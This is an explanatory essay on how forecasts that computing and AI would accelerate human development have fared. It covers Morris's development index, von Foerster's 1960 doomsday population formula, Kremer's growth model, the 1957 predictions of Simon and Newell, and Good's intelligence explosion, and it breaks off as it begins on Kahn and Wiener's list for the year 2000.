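# Forecasts that computing will accelerate human development, and how they have fared

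## What an acceleration of human development is, and how a forecast of one is scored

Since about 1960, economists, engineers and historians have forecast that computing will speed up human development as the Industrial Revolution did. Some expected the speedup to come from data and cheap calculation, others from artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that would require a person to think. Acceleration means that the growth rate rises, for example from 2% a year to 3% or 30%. An economy that grows by a steady 2% a year for a century ends up about seven times as large without accelerating. Forecasters can easily confuse growth with acceleration, and when they do, nobody can tell later whether the forecast came true.

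### The curve that steam bent

In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), the MIT management researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee compare the effect of computers to that of the steam engine. In an excerpt published in Policy Options, they write that progress was almost invisible for thousands of years, until James Watt's improved steam engine bent the curve of population and social development "almost ninety degrees". Steam freed people from the limits of muscle, and they argue that computers are now doing the same for mental power. Since mental power matters at least as much for progress as physical power, they reason, a vast boost to it should be a great boost to humanity. They call the present an inflection point, where the curve starts to bend a lot, but leave open whether it will bend as sharply as it did after Watt's engine.

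Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, created the curve and published it with his book *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010). It plots what he calls social development, roughly a society's ability to get things done. In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk on his later book of that name, Morris (2013) explained that he had copied the method of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, income and education into one number. Morris picked four other traits: energy capture per person, organisation, information technology and war-making. His index therefore measures the power of societies and gives little information about how well the people in them live.

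Each trait is worth up to 250 points, with the full 250 given to the highest level any society had reached by 2000. For organisation, Morris uses the population of the largest city. Tokyo, with 26.7 million people in 2000, gets the full 250, so one point stands for 106,800 residents. New York gets 156 points for its 16.7 million, London in 1900 gets 62, and a settlement of a thousand people gets a hundredth of a point. Morris scored a Western core, which begins in southwest Asia, and an Eastern core, which begins in China. For each, he added up the four traits with equal weights because he saw no reason to prefer any of them. The West reached 906 points in 2000, from full marks on three traits and New York's 156 for organisation.

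Morris extended both lines at their twentieth-century rates of change. They meet in 2103, at roughly 5,000 points. The index had risen by about 900 points from the Ice Age to 2000, and in this projection it rises more than four times as much in a single century. Morris concluded that the twenty-first century would be the greatest discontinuity in history. He thought the assumption of constant rates was conservative, because the first years after 2000 suggested to him that the rates were rising.

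Morris describes this projection as linear, but it can't be a straight line in points. The West's score was 906 at the end of the twentieth century, so it rose by at most 906 points during that century, and at that pace it would reach at most about 1,840 by 2103. To reach 5,000, it has to grow by a constant percentage, about 1.7% a year, which doubles it about every 42 years. Because that rate is constant, the extrapolation contains no acceleration. Any quantity growing at 1.7% a year adds about four and a half times its starting value every 103 years, so a forecaster who assumed the same rate in 1900 could also have predicted the greatest discontinuity in history.

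Morris did not treat the rise as certain. He found several collapses in the long record and attributed each to the same five forces: mass migration, epidemics, state failure, the breakdown of long-distance trade, and climate change. According to a review of his 2010 book in Quadrant, an Australian magazine, he called the two possible futures "Nightfall" and "the Singularity". In the talk he favored the rise. Choosing one matters for scoring because almost any dramatic century would bear out a forecast of either transformation or catastrophe.

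### What critics make of the index

Morris concedes that his graph is wrong and tries to estimate how wrong. He raised all Western scores by 10% and lowered all Eastern ones by 10%, then did the reverse, and the broad pattern held. At 20% he got absurd results, such as an ancient Rome more developed than Japan in 1900, so he infers that his errors are smaller than that. The test is relevant to his own question of which region led and when, but it has little bearing on acceleration, because multiplying a whole series by a constant doesn't change its growth rates. An error that changes over time could distort them, and the evidence does get worse further back, where the scores rest on fragments that archaeologists have dug up.

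The traits may also lose their meaning over time. In 2013 an audience member pointed out that information technology lets people live far from city centres, so a giant city might one day be a sign of poor organisation. Morris agreed that this could happen, and that indexes like his might look like a joke in 20 or 30 years. His projection implies cities of 140 million people by 2100, which he found hard to imagine. He also reports that fellow historians have complained that the Roman and British empires are too different in kind to measure on one scale. And he grants that many of the graphs that spike in the last two centuries overlap, because population, energy use and similar measures are partly the same phenomenon. The four rising traits therefore provide considerably less evidence than four independent measures would.

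Historians have also questioned what such a long curve can explain. In *How Big Should Historians Think*, Pomeranz (2011) called the 2010 book extraordinarily ambitious for trying to unify a vast subject around a few propositions. The blog post *The West and the East* (2013) objects that work on this scale describes lasting differences between two regions without explaining why they arose, whereas historians such as Pomeranz try to explain shifts over 50 or 100 years. The same objection applies to forecasting, because a curve with no account of its causes gives no reason to expect the next bend and no way to tell which invention would cause it.

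The index has another problem when applied to forecasts about computing, because information technology is one of its four traits. If computers improved a thousandfold and changed nothing else, the index would still rise sharply. It can show that something large happened around 1800, but it is a poor test of whether computing accelerates the rest of life.

### Steady growth, steps and infinity

Growth at a constant percentage rate appears to bend upward on a chart with a linear scale. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 2% every year reaches about 7 after one century, 52 after two, 380 after three and 2,750 after four. On a chart that covers all four centuries, the line stays in the bottom seventh for the first three and then seems to take off. If the chart ends at year 300 instead, the take-off appears about a century earlier. The position of the bend depends on where the chart ends,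 because the growth rate never changes.

A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor, say ten. Growth at a constant percentage becomes a straight line, while an acceleration still bends upwards. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and runs a podcast, Morris said that on a linear chart his scores seem to lie at zero until about 1800 and then turn almost straight up, while a logarithmic chart shows them growing very slowly for thousands of years before that. The sharp turn is therefore partly an effect of the linear scale. However, Morris noted in his 2013 talk that the lines go almost vertical in the last two centuries even on the logarithmic chart, so the Industrial Revolution still counts as an acceleration. Anyone who forecasts a second acceleration has to show a bend on the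 same kind of chart.

Three patterns of growth recur in these forecasts. One is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year and its doubling time stays the same. The doubling time in years is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$, where $g$ is the yearly growth rate as a decimal. For low rates, it is about 70 divided by the percentage.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 100 years, from a start of 1 |
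|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 700 years | 1.1 |
| 2% | 35 years | 7 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 31 |
| 10.5% | 7 years | 22,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 250 billion |

The second pattern is a step, in which growth is exponential at one rate and then at a higher one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris for 80,000 Hours, described human history this way. In his account, growth was 0.1% a year or less among hunter-gatherers, clearly faster under farming, and faster again, by a factor of perhaps three to ten, from the eighteenth century on. He took 3.5% a year as the recent average for the world economy. If that continues, the economy will be about 30 times larger in a century. If another step triples the rate to 10.5%, it will be 22,000 times larger. In the first few years, however, acceleration is hard to distinguish from continued growth at the old rate. Five years of growth at 3% instead of 2% makes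 output only 5% higher, and one bad recession can hide that difference.

In hyperbolic growth, the third pattern, the growth rate rises with the level already reached. Suppose the rate is proportional to the level, and the first doubling takes 100 years. The growth rate has then doubled too, so the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, and so on. These times never add up to more than 200 years. The first ten doublings take 199.8 years, and at year 200 the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can follow it that far, so a forecaster who uses such a formula should give the reader some idea of where it stops holding. Hyperbolic growth is also hard to distinguish from a staircase, because a few steps, each higher and shorter than the last, look much like a hyperbola when the data for the early ones are thin. The two patterns support different forecasts, since hyperbolic growth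 keeps speeding up by itself, while a staircase needs a new cause for each further step.

### What to measure

Most forecasters leave indexes aside and use gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Output per head is GDP divided by population. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain. Economists get it by subtraction:

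$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha g_K - (1-\alpha) g_L$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth of TFP, $g_Y$ of output, $g_K$ of capital and $g_L$ of hours worked, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third.

Suppose that in one year an economy's output grows by 3%, capital by 4%, hours by 1% and population by 0.5%. Output per head then grows by about 2.5%, labour productivity by 2% and TFP by 1%. If firms invest more, so that capital grows by 7% instead of 4%, output growth rises to 4% and labour productivity growth to 3%, but TFP growth stays at 1%. A forecast of faster labour productivity growth would then be right, but a forecast that new technology would get more out of the same labour and capital would be wrong.

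GDP values goods and services at their prices, so a free service adds little to it directly, however useful it is. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that much of what people now consume is information, and that digital goods follow different economics from physical ones. A forecaster can fairly predict gains outside GDP, but should name another measure beforehand, because anyone can claim unmeasured benefits once the official figures fall short.

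### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To be scored, a forecast needs a quantity and a date. It also needs a rule that specifies the country, the statistical series, the number of years to average over, and whether to use the first published figures or the revised ones. Finally, it needs a baseline, a simple rival forecast that it has to beat. Morris gave a quantity and a date, and joked that his 2103 was perfect because it was precise enough to prove him wrong and he would be dead by then. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give neither in the passage that sets out their thesis. They say the machine age is "a very big deal indeed" whether or not the curve of human development bends as it did for steam, so their claim can't be scored. Brynjolfsson later committed to numbers in a bet on American productivity.

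The natural baseline for a forecast of acceleration is that growth stays at its recent average. Suppose that average is 2% a year, and a forecaster predicts 4% a year over the next ten years. If growth turns out to be 2.5%, the forecaster was right that it would rise, but the baseline was closer. Output grew by 28% over the decade, compared with 22% under the baseline and 48% under the forecast. The forecast beats the baseline only if growth is above about 3%.

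People disagree about which baseline is the cautious one. Wiblin offered Morris two: that the future will look like the present, or that the long trend of rising growth rates will continue. Morris preferred to start from the long trends, and told the story of a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning for most of a year and that takes this as proof of safety, until Thanksgiving. A baseline of unchanged growth has a similar weakness, because it will be more accurate than forecasts of acceleration every year until one of them comes true. Its good record is a reason to ask for strong evidence of acceleration, but doesn't prove that acceleration won't happen. The long trend contains so few increases in the growth rate that almost any date for the next one would fit it.

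A forecast can be wrong about the date, the size or the mechanism. If the event comes late, the error is mild when the delay is short compared with the horizon, but serious when the forecaster keeps moving the date. The size is wrong when growth rises by less than forecast, as in the example of 2.5%. The mechanism is wrong when growth reaches the forecast number for another reason, such as people working longer hours when the forecast was about thinking machines. Such a forecast deserves little credit, because the reasoning behind it would not produce another correct forecast.

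Forecasts of what machines can do need separate scores from forecasts of what the economy will do, because a forecaster can be right about every machine and wrong about growth, or get growth right by luck despite being wrong about the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote their book because they were surprised by what machines could do, such as diagnose diseases, win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and drive cars, but their conclusion was about the economy. The economic effect of such machines also depends on what they cost, how long firms take to buy them and reorganise around them, and what share of all work they affect. Watt more than tripled the efficiency of the steam engine between 1765 and 1776, but the transformation, in a line of Morris's that Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote, "took several decades to unfold". A machine that makes some task cheaper may also raise growth only while it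 spreads, after which output is higher but grows at its old rate. For growth to stay higher, improvements have to keep coming at the faster pace.

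## The 1960 population formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Forecasts that growth will speed up until it hits a limit at a fixed date are older than computers. The American historian Henry Adams called a chapter of his autobiography "A Law of Acceleration" and dated it 1904. In it he noted that world coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840, which is a steady rate of growth, not an accelerating one. In a later essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electric phase of about 17 years and another phase of about four, and human thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years, the limit would come in about 2025. But the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Counted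 in months, 300 years is 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase would last five years instead of 17.

Half a century later, Heinz von Foerster gave this kind of forecast a proper equation. He was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois who worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. His forecast was about population and did not depend on computers, but later technology forecasts use the same mathematics.

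### A population that grows faster because it is larger

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science*, began with the usual account of animal populations. Let $N$ be the size of a population and $a$ its yearly growth rate, births minus deaths per head. In the usual account $a$ falls as $N$ rises, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily, and the population levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles behave roughly like this. People, the three argued, can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, so they let the growth rate rise with numbers:

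$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN, \qquad a = a_0 N^{1/k}$$

The solution is

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which the population becomes infinite, and $a_0$, $K$ and $k$ are constants. If $k$ is 1, growth is hyperbolic.

To find the constants, von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit gave $t_0 = 2026.87$, with a margin of 5.5 years either way, $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$ and $k = 0.99$. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. They had first described population size as having a weak effect on growth, but with $k$ so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, which they could choose as a joke because the margin of error was so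 wide.

With these values, the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and the next doubling takes about half the time left. Von Foerster and colleagues defended the extrapolation by arguing that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that they needed to extend their evidence by only 4%. That is true in calendar time, since 68 years is about 4% of two millennia, but the population would have to double infinitely many times in those 68 years. They also admitted, with some amusement, that the formula, extended backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe.

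### The formula against the count

The table compares the formula with rounded figures for actual population, in billions, and with the baseline of unchanged growth. World population grew by a fifth between 1950 and 1960, from about 2.5 billion to 3.0 billion, and the baseline assumes the same growth rate in every later decade.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth at the 1950s rate | Yearly growth in the formula |
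|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 14.4% |

The formula was too low until the early 1990s and then much too high. Steady growth came closer in every later year in the table, partly because it starts from the right number for 1960, which the formula underestimates by about 7%. Scaled up to match the 1960 count, the formula does about as well as steady growth until 1987. So even in the decades when the formula did well, its acceleration improved little on a constant growth rate.

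Demographers objected at once. Some letters to *Science* called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). One objection was that the population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That limit rules out infinity, but the formula's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, so the limit can't explain an error that was already large in 2000. The number of children women can bear sets a stricter limit. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so the formula's 14.4% growth in 2020 would have required each of them to give birth about every 21 months, even if nobody died.

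In 1962, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). His own forecast was also poor. The economist Javier Birchenall of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the formula in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that it consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The formula did not beat the simplest baseline, however.

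The replies to the critics carried all three names, but MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* reports, based on von Foerster's papers, that he wrote them alone. The replies defended both the mathematics and its conclusion. He drafted a withering answer to one letter, then had to rewrite it when he learned shortly before publication that the letter was a joke. It is hard to say how seriously he meant the forecast. He had trained as a magician, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population, but used the equation as a striking way to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is headed for trouble.

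The article's subtitle makes the forecast conditional, with population approaching infinity if it grows as it did over the last two millennia. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to stop that growth with a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would cut the birth rate to about half, or slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate is now a little under half its 1960 level. A forecast that a trend will reach a certain point if it continues can't be wrong. This one therefore wasn't refuted when its condition failed, but it also deserves no credit for the years in which the trend did continue.

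### Ahead of schedule while growth slowed

Researchers returned to the formula at least twice before it failed. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article by the mathematician James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table shows that population in 1987 was about 0.3 billion above the formula. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still had population ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, while MacEachern dates the shortfall from about 1993. The two accounts nearly agree, because the formula gives about 5.6 billion for 1994 and the actual population was very close to that.

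These comparisons use the level of population, but a forecast of acceleration is about the growth rate. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the all-time peak of that rate in the early 1960s. By 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, while actual growth was below 2% and had been falling for two decades. Population stayed above the formula's curve because it had started above it and had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s. Checking the growth rate would have revealed the failure well before 1993.

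About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, when the formula's population reaches infinity. For the day before, it gives about 60 trillion, which would leave each person about two square metres of land.

Birchenall argues that the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for a permanent law. He writes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of early farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. To show how easily the same mistake works in the other direction, he applies Japan's present rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, to the whole world and, in a mock forecast, predicts that no one will be left on 5 May 3108. His arithmetic is off, since at that rate about two million people would still be alive then.

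### One curve or several

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko of the University of Maryland refitted the formula to modern data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots one divided by the population. If $k$ is 1, hyperbolic growth on this chart is a straight line that falls to zero on the date when the formula makes the population infinite, so departures from it are easy to see.

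Yakovenko found a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000. Extended forward, it reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 formula's date of 2026. Population grew almost exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling roughly every 1,900 years, and then its growth slowly accelerated until about 1700. Around 1693, the number of people added each year suddenly quadrupled relative to the old curve. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

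This undermines the claim about earlier rulers. The curve that fits the data before 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. A mathematician who had known that curve in 1700 would have missed the 2026 date by about 1,100 years, whereas von Foerster and colleagues thought Elizabeth I could have come within 110. The 1960 formula also implies about 95 million people in the year 1, and Yakovenko's curve gives about twice that. The pattern held for about three hundred years rather than two thousand, and it began with a break that nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve.

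After 2000 the data depart from the straight line. Yakovenko adds a term that keeps the curve from reaching infinity, and gets a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. He expects growth to end early because its time scale has shrunk to about the length of a human life and can't shrink further, an argument he takes from the physics of turbulence rather than from births and deaths. The Slovenian report *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'* puts world population at about 8.3 billion, already slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which run a little lower than the UN's. His curve is also symmetrical, so world population has to fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average decline of about 1.1% a year, which is faster than Japan's natural decrease today. His fit is a useful description of the past three centuries,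 but I would put little weight on the peak.

### Why the loop worked, and why it broke

Von Foerster and his students assumed that numbers raise growth but gave little account of how. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his model more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the same land feed more people. With the amount of land fixed, output is

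$$Y = A N^{\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology and $\beta$, which is less than 1, measures how much extra hands add on the same land. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and anyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows in proportion to population:

$$g_A = cN$$

Here $c$ is a constant. Finally, Kremer assumed that whenever output per head rises above subsistence, population grows until it is back there. Output per head is $A N^{\beta - 1}$, and it stays constant only if population grows $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast as technology:

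$$g_N = \frac{g_A}{1-\beta} = \frac{c}{1-\beta}\,N$$

If $\beta$ is two thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology. The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with $k$ equal to 1.

Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years and found that growth had mostly risen with population. He also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. The model implies that the regions with the most people should have advanced fastest. By 1500 their technology ranked in that order, and the population of Flinders Island had died out. But the comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in crops, animals and climate.

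The loop broke where more output was supposed to lead to more people. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, explains that the fast growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, above all among children. Once few children died, growth could accelerate little further from this source. Meanwhile people came to want fewer children, about two almost everywhere according to surveys, so humanity already had a peoplo-stat. Ediev still thinks the close historical fit may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge.

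In Kremer's equations, technology keeps growing after population stops, but at the constant rate $cN$, so growth becomes exponential instead of hyperbolic. Output per head rises because extra output no longer leads to more people. A larger population also seems to speed up technology less than the model predicts. Population has nearly tripled since 1960, so the model implies that technology should be advancing almost three times as fast, but productivity growth in rich countries has been slower since the 1970s than it was before.

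### Buying researchers instead of raising them

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggested that AI could restore the feedback loop between economic output and new ideas. He marked this "Very speculative" and credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a note that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) reproduces. On this view, extra output used to lead to more people, some of whom had ideas. Now it leads to higher incomes, and money can't quickly produce more researchers because they take decades to raise and train. If AI systems could do research, money could buy them directly.

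In Kremer's terms, the growth of technology would then depend on the number of people plus the number of AI researchers. Suppose that AI does nearly all research, that its price is constant and that a fixed share of output pays for it. The number of researchers then doubles whenever output doubles, regardless of births, so technology grows twice as fast and the next doubling of output takes about half as long. Other forecasters have fitted the same kind of curve to world output or applied the same reasoning to software that improves itself.

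The argument depends on AI taking over all of a researcher's work. If a necessary step still requires a person, the number of people who can do it limits the pace of research, however many machines a company buys. The argument also assumes that ideas don't become harder to find as fast as the number of researchers grows, which the record since 1960 gives some reason to doubt. Birchenall draws a similar caution from the formula's history, that current progress in AI may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. Evidence for Alexander's loop would be a productivity growth rate that keeps rising as spending on AI research rises.

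## The 1950s and 1960s forecasts of machines that could do any human work

Alexander's loop requires machines that can do all of a researcher's work. The founders of AI forecast such machines before von Foerster published his formula, and several gave dates.

### Four forecasts for 1967

The best-known list of predictions from this period is in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of an address that Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, prepared with the computer scientist Allen Newell and gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs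 or statements about programs.

Simon and Newell were addressing operations researchers, who used computers for problems with numerical data and a known method of solution, such as scheduling a factory. They argued that most decisions in an organisation don't fit this description. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find the right words rather than calculate a number. Simon and Newell claimed to know, in a limited area, how to program computers to handle such problems using heuristics, rules of thumb that often find an answer but don't guarantee one.

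The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show how little evidence Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic, but only for theorems that people had already proved. Another program learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music using what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina, and a competent judge had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned his listeners that successful examples were still very few. He based his ten-year forecast on these programs and the speed of recent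 research, but he had no series of measurements, such as chess ratings over several years, to extrapolate from.

In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous catalogue of AI forecasts. In the Chessprogramming wiki's article *Herbert Simon*, a man who had read about the program behind the forecast recalls laughing because he knew too much about chess. On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The match wasn't for the title, but it seems fair to count the forecast as fulfilled, 39 and a half years after the address. That was about thirty years late, a serious error for a ten-year forecast. Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

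The music forecast is hard to score, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics would have to agree, or how many, and one judge had already praised ILLIAC's music. Whether the psychology forecast came true depends on what counts as a theory. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon's view that a program that simulates human thought is a psychological theory in the same sense that the equations of physics are theories. By 1967, psychologists who studied thinking had borrowed a good deal from computing, but most theories of personality, emotion and social behaviour had nothing to do with programs. The writer Pamela McCorduck, a friend of Simon's, recalls in her book *This Could Be Important* that none of the four forecasts came true soon, and that he explained why to her, "not entirely convincingly".

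### The theorem, almost sixty years late

The forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem within ten years had a deadline of 1967, or 1968 if counted from publication. No computer had done so by then. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The theorem was new, but a person had proposed it, and few mathematicians outside the field needed it.

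Results from 2026 fit the forecast much better. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that September by the AI company OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, within a finite time. OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, described the problem as apparently settled but said that evaluating the work and assigning credit would take time. Its official statement of the problem accepts an example with an external force, but whether a singularity can form without one remains open.

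The argument comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Such a check is strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but mathematicians still have to confirm that those definitions express the intended question. OpenAI's next release was less fully verified. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 families of related results. Many but not all had Lean versions. A day later OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, leaving 719. Li and colleagues caution that these are counts of manuscripts, and that nobody outside has certified each one as a breakthrough.

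As of mid-October 2026, the forecast has probably been fulfilled, subject to the Clay Institute's review. It took almost 69 years instead of ten. If EQP's proof counts as important enough, it took 39 years, about as long as the chess forecast.

### Any work within twenty years

Simon went further, claiming that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work a person can do. Writers often date this claim to 1965, based on his book *The Shape of Automation* from that year, which would make the deadline 1985. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced many such forecasts to their original texts. His *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) dates this one to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

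In the same passage Simon predicted that people would keep working, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or give two haircuts, and a person can process five invoices or give one haircut. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up processing 50 invoices for each haircut, whereas a person gives up only five, so people will cut hair as long as machines are scarce. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work on rough ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services.

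Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it less clear that Simon was predicting machines with general human ability. But because of comparative advantage, people would have jobs even if machines could do everything, so Simon could still have been predicting such machines. If he was, the forecast was badly wrong. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated a general scientific text and that none was about to. The successful programs of the early 1980s were expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to one narrow task. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

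In 1997, twelve years after the later of his two deadlines, Simon said that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday environments. He made this point in the part he wrote with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), which discussed the chess match three months after it ended. He didn't mention his old forecasts. His economic prediction about who would do which job remains untested because machines that can do any human work don't exist yet.

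### Good's machine that designs machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good explained why a sufficiently able machine might cause an acceleration. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

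Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but that isn't enough to show that an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose a machine needs a year to design a successor that is twice as good a designer. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, the successor finishes it in six months, the one after that in three, and so on, as in von Foerster's formula. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every generation needs a year and progress is exponential. If it takes three times as much, the generations need 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress slows. Good's argument doesn't include an estimate of how fast the work gets harder. Modern equations for his feedback are attempts to supply one.

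Good's evidence for the date was mainly a theory of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that thoughts correspond to assemblies of neurons that excite one another, and Good modified this idea to explain how a brain or a machine might store and recall meanings. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. This was a promising mechanism, since large neural networks are the basis of today's leading AI systems. But a theory of how brains work gave him no way to calculate when someone would build an artificial one.

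Good gave several other dates, which Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century, would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a machine like a human baby would mostly be a matter of expense, and a little more money would produce a baby Newton, which people could educate and ask to design a better machine. By 1970 his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine was 1994, give or take ten years.

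The year 2000 passed without such a machine. One failure is weak evidence against a forecast that Good called only more probable than not, since someone who gives events a 60% chance should be wrong four times in ten. But all the date ranges he gave have now passed, the last in 2004. His central date also moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970, so by his estimate the machine was further away in 1970 than it had been in 1959.

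In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains obvious errors, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. But in 1967 he had written that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Many of his colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that.

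### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute think tank, made a much broader set of forecasts with Anthony Wiener. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) scored the list after the deadline in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

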